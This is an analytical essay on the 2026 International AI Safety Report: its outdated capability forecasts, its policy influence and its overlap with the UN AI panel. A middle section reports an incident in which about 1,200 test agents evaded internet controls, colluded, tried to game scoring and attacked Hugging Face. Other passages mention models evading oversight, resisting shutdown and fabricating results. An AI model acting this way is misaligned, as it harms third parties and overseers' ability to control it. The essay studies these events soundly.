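The edition counts both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions. Systems still invent facts and write faulty code, and people have less chance to catch an agent's mistakes because it acts on its own.

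On wider social effects, the International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The full chapter on jobs, unlike the summary, explains that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. Relying on AI may also weaken people's skills. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of working with AI.

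Safeguards have improved, but determined users can still sometimes get round them, so several layers of protection work better than one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to safeguard because developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Because some safeguards will fail, the International AI Safety Report also discusses ways to limit the damage, such as strengthening critical infrastructure.

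### The evidence dilemma in practice

The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 faced the evidence dilemma themselves. They acted without proof that their models could help a novice build a biological weapon. The safeguards may therefore have been an unnecessary expense, but if the developers had waited, the proof might have come from an attack.

With jobs, the choice is less stark because the harm would probably build up gradually and governments could adjust. But studies of retraining, a common proposal for helping displaced workers, show mixed results, so a government that waits for clear evidence of job losses may have no proven remedy.

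Bengio and colleagues try to ease the dilemma by stating how strong the evidence for each risk is and what evidence is still missing. Governments then have to guess less, but they must still decide how much risk to accept while they wait for better evidence.

The dilemma is also getting worse. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so the evidence governments could get before a release is becoming less trustworthy. Outsiders also know little about the systems that developers use only internally. Reviewing published research adds further delay.

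### From half an hour to three hours

The best-known number in the 2026 edition shows how much that delay can matter. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably handle some coding jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier.

The figure comes from a method developed at METR. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI agent and estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The half hour is how long a person would need for tasks at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The agent itself may be much faster or slower.

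The length of the tasks AI systems can complete depends heavily on the success rate researchers accept. At a 50% success rate, the best systems in the edition could complete tasks of just over two hours. The International AI Safety Report points out that even 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

By 8 May 2026, the highest measured value at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026). That is about six times the edition's figure, three months after publication. Bengio and colleagues had reported that the task length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, going from half an hour to three hours would take about 18 months. Even counting from the end of November 2025, the cut-off for the edition's evidence, agents would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027, about a year later than they did.

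The two figures are not strictly comparable. The edition used research from 2025, and METR introduced a new version of its measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. Two months later, METR also changed its statistical assumptions. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explains this second change, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20% and so cannot account for the increase. The edition's number is also rounded, and another passage gives 25 minutes. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the rise is certainly large.

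METR's publication of 29 January also helps to explain why the seven-month doubling time was misleading. That figure was an average over six years, but since 2024 the length of tasks that AI models could complete with 50% success had doubled every 89 days. The publication came out five days before the edition, too late to be included.

A figure that doubles every seven months will be about three times higher by the time the next annual report appears, and one that doubles every 89 days will be about 17 times higher. An annual report cannot keep such figures current. A page that the team updated every month would suit them better.

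The edition's forecasts had a similar problem. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The experts were clearly too cautious, although Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected many of the problems after the forecast.

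The findings on employment have held up much better. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the report's earlier finding of little effect on employment overall and some decline for people starting their careers. Firms and labour markets change more slowly than AI models do, so a yearly review is less likely to fall behind.

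### The Hugging Face incident and the loss-of-control chapter

In its chapter on loss of control, the International AI Safety Report considers only severe scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, this requires that the systems have the necessary capabilities, that they tend to use them harmfully, and that people deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. The report concluded that systems at the time were not capable enough.

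Five months after the report was published, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. A powerful model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

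The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for other ways to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

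The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though the investigators say that any important removals are marked in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The table compares the edition's findings with what happened in July.

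| | What the 2026 edition reported | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents lose track of long tasks and cannot yet operate alone for long periods | Agents kept joint projects going for several days |
| Harmful tendency | Models exploit loopholes in tests and have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories | Agents tried to cheat the scoring and attacked another company in the process |
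| Opportunity | The danger depends on a system's access and permissions, and on what it connects to | Agents reached shared systems and the internet despite controls |
| Cooperation | Some researchers worry about collusion between agents, but evidence is limited | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack |
| Detection | Models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after it ended |

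The last entry comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

Bengio saw the incident as confirmation. He co-chairs the UN panel, which published its own paper on the incident in September, and in that role he said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. But he was judging a framework from his own report, and the three conditions are general enough to fit many accidents. The chapter's more specific points are better evidence of foresight. It had cited early findings that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the way people score them, which is close to what METR described. It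 had also warned that a system's access to other computers would affect how much harm it could do.

Bengio and colleagues gave much less attention to cooperation between agents. Their chapter lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception and self-replication, but not the ability of many agents to work together. They found it reassuring that individual agents could not carry out long plans. But METR found that the agents it studied reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, so the weakness of a single agent is less reassuring than it seemed.

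The report also treated tests mainly as a source of evidence, which models might distort. In July the test caused the harm, before OpenAI had released the model most responsible.

This was not loss of control by the edition's strict definition, since the attack ended and OpenAI later contained the agents. But it is unclear how much human oversight contributed to this outcome. The activity died down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many stopped at once.

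This was not an isolated case. METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including the Hugging Face attack, as Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. The lawsuit uses the term much more broadly than Bengio's report does, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

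### The Key Updates

Bengio's team recognised the problem of delay before the 2026 edition. In his foreword to the first Key Update, which the UK government published, Bengio wrote that important changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised timely evidence that would still meet the full report's standards.

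The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, according to *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It described new training techniques that let AI systems reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and explained what these advances meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. The second followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

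The first Key Update corrected the January 2025 edition mainly by bringing it up to date. Systems that reason in steps became mainstream only after that edition appeared. The team had less reason to change its view of AI's overall direction, and Bengio and colleagues later judged that developments since January 2025 had largely matched the rapid progress they had described.

Another Key Update is overdue by the team's own reasoning, but none appears to have come out by mid-November 2026. In June the Australian department revised its page on the November update, *Second key update* (2025), which still mentions only two. The first came out less than nine months after the January 2025 edition. More than nine months have passed since the February 2026 edition, and in that time agents have become much more capable and hundreds of them have attacked a company.

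### Does the Report exaggerate the risks or understate them?

Some experts think the most extreme outcomes are implausible, because AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If they are right, a chapter on loss of control takes attention away from harms that people already suffer. Critics of the Bletchley summit made a similar complaint about its agenda. The complaint applies more to the 2026 edition than to the first, because the 2026 edition kept loss of control but dropped bias and privacy.

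Bengio replied, in an interview with Transformer when the edition came out, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had evidence behind them. He was referring to early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising when they were being tested. The edition's contents also count against the charge, because only the sections on loss of control and on biological and chemical weapons, out of eight on risks, deal mainly with disasters that have not happened.

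The July incident strengthens Bengio's case, because behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in laboratories harmed a real company. It also weakens the argument that monitoring will catch such behaviour in time. But it provides little evidence about human extinction, the most extreme outcome in the chapter, because breaking into a company's systems falls far short of escaping human control permanently.

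Events since February give more support to the opposite criticism, that the Report understates fast-moving risks. The task-length trend, the mathematics forecasts and the account of what agents could do on their own all proved too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the July incident gave her personal opinion that it was a "major warning shot", and possibly the last. If the incident surprised a specialist who studies such systems, the Report can hardly be faulted for not predicting it.

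The writers could also point out that one of the edition's four OECD scenarios has progress accelerating sharply, and that they repeatedly warned of uncertainty. Reviewers who rely on published research will almost always lag when a field speeds up. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a minister who has to make a decision. The edition notes that experts disagree on which scenario is most likely, so a reader had no way of knowing that the slower ones deserved less weight.

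*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, criticises the Report's focus on technical ways of reducing risk. It draws on system safety, an engineering approach that studies how people, organisations and machines together cause accidents. It also distinguishes reliability from safety, since a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. The first edition itself acknowledged that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

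The 2026 edition partly answers this objection with sections on institutional problems and on society's ability to recover from failures. The July incident shows why the objection matters, because a better test of the models' abilities would not have corrected any of the decisions made by OpenAI's staff. They had reduced the models' safeguards, connected the agents to shared infrastructure and unknowingly given some of them impossible tasks.

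## Who uses the report, and does it change decisions?

The best-documented use of the Report is in California. In 2025, experts advising the state's governor relied on the first full edition, and legislators then cited the experts' advice in a law on frontier AI. California would probably have passed a similar law without the Report. The evidence that the Report has had influence elsewhere is weaker.

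Governments can mention a scientific assessment in a declaration, learn from it, cite it in a law or official guidance, or change a decision because of it. A changed decision matters most but is the hardest to prove, because officials rarely write down what they would have done without the assessment.

### Summit declarations and ministers' forewords

A mention of the Report in a summit declaration is weak evidence that it influenced decisions. The governments at Bletchley Park backed the Report before anyone had written it, and a government can welcome a document without accepting any of its findings. A better test is whether the findings appear in the declaration. Both full editions discussed biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and both came out shortly before a summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration names any of these dangers.

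Timing may be part of the reason, since EU governments received the Paris text for adoption nine days after the first edition came out, and India's near-final draft is dated a week after the second. But the negotiators' governments had nominated many of the people who reviewed the Report's drafts, so the findings would hardly have surprised them. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced when the second edition appeared that the edition would "inform discussions" in New Delhi. It may have done so in meetings, but there is no sign of it in the declaration.

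In their forewords to the 2026 edition, the ministers Kanishka Narayan and Ashwini Vaishnaw describe the Report as a guide for governments. Narayan calls it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Vaishnaw says it should help governments and others shape national strategies, and he singles out "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Neither minister names a policy that his government changed because of the Report.

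British officials know the findings, since staff at the AI Security Institute help to produce the Report. But the Report's influence in Britain is harder to isolate, because the institute also tests models itself and would know much of the evidence anyway. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whose job includes promoting the findings in their own countries, could help by recording which officials asked for a briefing and what those officials did afterwards.

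### The EU code of practice

At first glance, the Report clearly seems to have influenced the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, who also advised him on the Report's 2026 edition. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The January 2025 edition of the Report covers much the same risks.

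But the code's safety chapter never mentions the Report, and much of the code's structure is older than the first full edition. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was open for comments until 15 January 2025, two weeks before that edition came out. It already included safety frameworks, outside risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. The drafters may have drawn on the interim report of 2024, and Bengio knew what his own team was writing. Either group could have taken ideas from the other, and both could have taken them from the companies' existing frameworks.

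The drafters did name one outside study, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, as guidance that companies can compare their security measures with. A code needs measures that companies can carry out, and the Report is harder to cite for these because it leaves the choice of measures to others. The Report could still gain a formal role, because Samwald and colleagues tell companies looking for risks to consider information from initiatives that the EU's AI Office endorses, and the office could endorse the Report.

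### From the Report to a Californian law

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted a solution based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, according to a State Assembly analysis of a later bill. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group.

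The group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. They say that they "build directly upon" the first edition of the Report. They used it for their account of what AI could and could not do. They also adopted its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams, from those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks.

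The Report's passage on the evidence dilemma mattered most. Bommasani and colleagues quote it, then go further than the Report by arguing that governments that lack evidence can use policy to make sure more is produced. They therefore consider public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

California legislators took up the working group's advice in SB 53. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite the group's report, along with testimony from hearings, as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to produce the kind of evidence the group wanted. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its capabilities and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must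 also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

An assessment can also influence policy without being credited. GovTech's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* summarised the working group's advice and presented the three categories of risk as California's own. A legislator who learned of them there would not have known that they came from Bengio's team.

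### Would California have acted anyway?

California would probably have passed SB 53 without the report. The legislature had passed SB 1047 five months before the first full edition came out, and Newsom had accepted the need for safety rules when he vetoed it. Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* later added Michigan and Massachusetts to the list and reported signs of a consensus on safety frameworks. SB 53 also had organised support. A second California State Assembly analysis names three advocacy groups as sponsors and lists labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic among its supporters.

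The working group's advice might not have been very different either. The group also relied on case studies of the internet, consumer products and energy. For example, tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, which is a good argument for transparency regardless of one's views on AI. For the idea that policy should generate evidence, the group cited other research.

The Report most likely helped by giving the group a description of the science it could trust. The group did not have to spend its roughly nine months settling what AI could do or where experts disagreed, which probably made its advice better and harder to dismiss. The Report is much less likely to have determined whether California passed a law.

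California's use of the Report is not a fully independent endorsement. Bengio reviewed a draft of the group's advice, and its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition. Bommasani was also a vice-chair for the EU code. Many of these projects draw on the same small community of experts, who may cite each other's work partly because they know it well.

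### The launch at Daystar University in Kenya

In September 2026, seven months after its publication, the 2026 edition had a launch event at Daystar University. Researchers, policymakers and the British High Commissioner attended, and Emmanuel Kata of the ICT Security Directorate represented the government, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. Kata said that a draft of Kenya's AI policy was being validated and that public consultation would follow once senior officials had approved it.

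The published account of the event shows that it informed officials, but not that it changed a decision. The draft policy already existed, and Kata's remarks in the account don't link any part of it to the Report. The findings could still affect the policy during the consultation. Laban Ayiro, the university's vice-chancellor, wanted people who know about AI to take part.

Kenya's interest in AI safety has other sources too. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy on technology, said discussions had gained momentum after a session between Presidents William Ruto and Emmanuel Macron at a summit in Nairobi. Kenya also has a seat on the panel that reviews the Report, so some people in Nairobi probably knew the findings long before the launch.

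Press coverage brought the findings to a wider public, but not always accurately. One article in The Standard reported that AI adoption across Africa, Asia and Latin America remained below 10%, whereas Bengio and colleagues say only that adoption is likely below 10% in much of those regions. A second article in The Standard explained the evidence dilemma clearly.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

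Researchers who study environmental assessments, including David Cash and William Clark, use three criteria to explain why governments act on some assessments and ignore others.

| Criterion | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The assessment answers a question that decision-makers have | Ozone assessments compared how different cuts in harmful chemicals would affect the ozone layer |
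| Credibility | Decision-makers trust the evidence and the reasoning | European governments negotiating over acid rain could check the data on their own emissions |
| Legitimacy | The people concerned regard the process as fair | Developing countries complained that few of their scientists took part in the early IPCC |

The Report is more relevant to some readers than to others. It suited California's working group, which also concentrated on frontier models and left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, but it suits Kenya less well. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes the risks of a model's abilities from the risks that arise when an institution uses it. The second kind of risk can remain even when a model passes every frontier safety test. For example, credit scoring may shut out informal workers, or a medical translation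 system may fail in a language nobody tested.

Liz Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so she is one of the people the Report would have to convince. She criticises global safety work in general, but her criticism applies especially to the 2026 edition because Bengio dropped bias from its scope. This made the edition more useful to officials who deal with frontier developers, but less useful to those who mostly deal with ordinary systems bought from abroad.

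The Report's main strength is its credibility. Bommasani and colleagues called it a "high-quality international effort" and valued its openness about where experts disagree. But it dated quickly, and less than five months after the first edition came out, Bommasani and colleagues had to supplement it with newer evidence from AI companies' own reports, including Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

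The Report's record on legitimacy is mixed. The Californian experts cited its international panel as one reason they trusted it. But the panel can only comment, and most of the writers work in Europe or North America. Orembo reports that at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister noted that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. A review of published research, whoever writes it, will therefore contain the least information about the countries where researchers have studied AI least.

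Improving one of these qualities can damage another. Governments might feel more committed to the Report if they approved its wording, as they do with IPCC summaries, but readers could then suspect that a government had kept out statements it objected to.

### Should the Report recommend policies?

The main argument for leaving out recommendations is that governments with very different laws can support the same document. China, India and the EU have all nominated experts to review it. A second argument is that researchers can estimate how likely a harm is, but how much risk a society should accept is a political question.

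California's example gives this argument some support. The working group could consider the findings alongside the state's own powers and experience, and it reached conclusions that suited a state where many leading AI companies are based, whereas an international recommendation would have had to suit every country.

The same case also shows how much work the Report leaves to its readers. The Californian report names 23 contributors, most of them from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment, and few governments can assemble such a group. An official with a small staff may read that safety tests are becoming less reliable and still not know whether to demand more tests, require incident reports or restrict a model's use. Because the Report makes no recommendations, a government can also praise it without having to explain why it did nothing.

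The Report has a policy of recommending nothing, but the United States still declined to back the 2026 edition. Some readers find proposals in it anyway. The second article in The Standard said that the Report "proposes" finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do.

It would be better to describe options and their likely effects. For a government that wants earlier warning of dangerous behaviour, the Report could compare incident reporting with outside testing on cost and strength of evidence. The 2026 edition already does part of this when it assesses safeguards. A separate guide by different authors could go further and adapt the options to governments with few specialists. Because the guide would be separate, a government that disliked it could still support the Report.

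## Should the report continue alongside the UN's scientific panel?

The UN panel now covers much of the Report's subject. Its members published a paper on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, while the Report's team appeared not to have issued a Key Update about it by mid-November. But the panel's members relied on the Report for part of what they wrote about frontier risks, and they publish only findings that most of them accept. The Report is worth keeping if it supplies the detail and the open disagreements that the panel leaves out.

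### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide what its next set of reports will cover and nominate experts to write them. The authors work in groups on the physical science of climate change, on its effects and how people can adapt, and on ways to limit it. They review published research, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, and revise their chapters after rounds of comments from other experts and from governments.

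The authors also write a summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). If the authors call an effect "very likely" and one delegation wants "likely", delegates and authors have to agree on a word before the line is approved. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

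The IPCC gains acceptance from this procedure, because a government that has approved every line can hardly dismiss the summary afterwards. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with getting IPCC findings into national and international policy. But it is slow, with a set of reports taking five to seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Oweke adds that governments are finding it harder to agree on the texts as climate change becomes more politicised.

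### Why the model fits AI badly

An AI assessment on the IPCC's timetable would be of little use for tracking capabilities. Even if the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years.

Climate scientists also have better evidence, since AI companies keep much of the most useful data about frontier models private. Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to countries' strategic interests. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, and that this funding favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society.

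Some other international scientific bodies give governments a smaller role. Member governments of IPBES, which assesses biodiversity, approve its summaries, but usually in less detail. IPBES takes about three years to produce a report and also uses government documents and indigenous knowledge. UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, lets governments provide data and comment on drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought UNSCEAR's approach would suit AI poorly, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing the technology's economic benefits.

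### How governments designed the UN panel

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers called for a body of AI experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, but governments did not copy the IPCC. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted some say in how the panel was run and more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

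Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the UN panel would set its own rules. They did limit the panel to non-military AI, so its members also leave out the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, according to the list published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Eight are from African countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs.

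Oweke doubts that governments can keep industry influence out of the panel, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that members disclosed conflicts of interest continually and strictly limited who could attend their meetings or see their documents.

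### How the panel's members reach agreement

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to publish its findings by July. Its members divided into seven working groups, spent three days together in Madrid in April and held more than 60 online meetings. Each member could accept or reject the final text. Anyone who rejected it could have the disagreement recorded in the report but could not block publication. Bengio said in June that nobody had done so, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

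Ressa told the same meeting that the members had not found national differences especially hard to overcome. But she warned governments that because 40 scientists had to agree, they would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that she repeated the point when the report came out, saying that members had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The panel has therefore avoided bargaining between governments, though its members still have to bargain with each other.

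### What the panel has published

For the preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven areas:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
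- management, governance and reliability

The panel's broad remit lets its members examine harms that have little to do with frontier capabilities. One of their examples is machine translation of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations, "smallpox" has become "syphilis", and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics have been told that they had received insecticides. Such errors can kill people, but an assessment of emerging risks could easily miss them.

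But the panel's members, like the Report, covered frontier risks. They wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risks could lead to "catastrophic outcomes". They also described laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The September paper covered AI agents, misaligned goals (those that differ from what people intended) and loss of control. According to Hindustan Times, the panel's members argued that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The eventual end of the attack on Hugging Face did not reassure them. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it.

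The panel's members use "loss of control" for any situation where people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI agent, while the Report's 2026 edition uses it only for near-irreversible cases. A minister who consults both assessments, which Bengio helped to lead, could therefore find different answers on whether the July attack was a loss of control.

### Three assessments compared

| | The Report | UN panel | IPCC |
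|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Support from governments at Bletchley Park; no permanent mandate | General Assembly resolution; non-military AI only | Standing body of 195 member governments |
| Authors | More than 30 writers; the Chair has the final say | 40 experts, appointed for three years | Scientists whom governments and others nominate |
| Role of governments | Nominate reviewers, who cannot block the text | Appoint the members and question the co-chairs; do not approve the text | Set the scope, review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
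| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in seven areas | Climate change, its effects and responses to it |
| Speed | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates | Yearly, with shorter papers on particular themes | Five to seven years |
| Funding | British government, at least in part | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund so far | Contributions from governments |
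| Recommendations | None | None | None |

Governments kept asking the UN panel for recommendations. At the June briefing, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. Bengio replied that making recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. In July, however, the panel's members came close to making one when they called a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

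### The 2024 proposal for two assessments

Pouget and colleagues published their proposal in August 2024, before the UN panel existed, after a workshop with experts on AI and international relations. They argued that no single organisation could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous, inclusive and acceptable to governments. Bringing in more countries slows the work and adds subjects to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous but excludes the newest information.

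They proposed dividing the work. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, which governments would help write, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI at least once a year and keep editorial control. The scientists' report would resemble Bengio's, but would involve more countries and have a permanent host.

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for the scientists' report.

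| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies around the world. It often raises money project by project, which makes it a less dependable host than its other ratings suggest.

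At least two of the paper's 24 co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, worked on the Report's 2026 edition, so the paper is not an entirely outside view of whether such a report should continue.

### How well has the proposal held up?

Governments set up a UN panel of independent scientists that reports every year, and gave themselves no power to approve its text. This is almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN. They had warned that a purely scientific UN process might yield less information about risks and still fail to win the political acceptance that makes the UN useful.

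Their worry about risks has not come true so far. The panel's members warned of catastrophe in July and devoted a paper to loss of control in September. At the launch, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it grew more capable, Xinhua reported. But the panel's treatment is thinner than the Report's, covering all its subjects in about 35 pages plus references, while the Report's 2026 edition runs to 220 pages.

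It is too early to judge whether governments will accept the panel's work. About 35 speakers at the June briefing, including delegates from China, Russia, India and the EU, welcomed it. The United States did not speak. Governments have not yet seen the panel's report, so whether they use its findings will be a better test than their praise.

The UN was also faster than Pouget and colleagues expected. The panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, whereas Bengio's team needed about six months for the interim report of 2024. The September paper followed about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Pouget and colleagues' forecast of a slow UN process was partly about the IPCC-style report they were proposing, so events have not refuted it. But they also assumed that the UN would struggle to give frontier risks enough attention, and the panel has done better at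 this than they feared.

They were right that Britain might have to keep the Report going for a while, since none of the three possible hosts has taken it over. The safety institutes now look like a weaker choice than they did in 2024. Now that the US government has changed its institute's priorities, the network no longer seems to deserve a "strong" rating for resistance to political disputes.

### Does the Report complement the panel?

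Bengio's claim that the 2026 edition complements the panel's work holds for subjects such as bias and environmental effects, which he left to the panel. It is much weaker for frontier risks, which both now cover, since Bengio had no control over the panel's mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told the panel's members at their first meeting that this mandate was "intentionally broad" and included frontier systems (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

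In June, Britain's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the Report. Ressa replied at the end of the meeting that the Report had been "an important source for our panel" and that its members had relied on it. She did not say how the two teams would divide the work in future. Bengio, who could have spoken for both teams, did not address the question.

### One scientist in charge of both

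Bengio's two roles make the assessments easier to coordinate, because someone who knows what one team is planning can help the other avoid repeating it. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that the two assessments share advisers, experts or staff.

But Bengio's roles also make agreement between the two assessments less informative. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Report's 2026 edition on the pace of AI progress, the evidence dilemma and the possible misuse of open models. Readers may take these citations as independent confirmation of the Report's findings, although Bengio led both teams. The citations still provide some confirmation, because Bengio has the final say over the Report but had to persuade most of his 39 colleagues on the panel.

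Bengio may also have too much to do. While drafting the preliminary report, most panel members had two or three meetings a week, and a full annual report will probably take more work. If he fell ill or lost governments' trust, both assessments would suffer. A different chair for the next edition would reduce these risks, but the Report would lose the only leader it has had.

### The case for ending the Report

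The panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, members from every region and its own secretariat. It has shown it can deal with frontier risks and respond quickly to events. Closing the Report would save money and free experts to help the panel. It would also spare officials in small ministries from reading two assessments that sometimes define the same term differently. In June, Brazil's delegate warned against institutional fragmentation. Even Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one assessment were possible.

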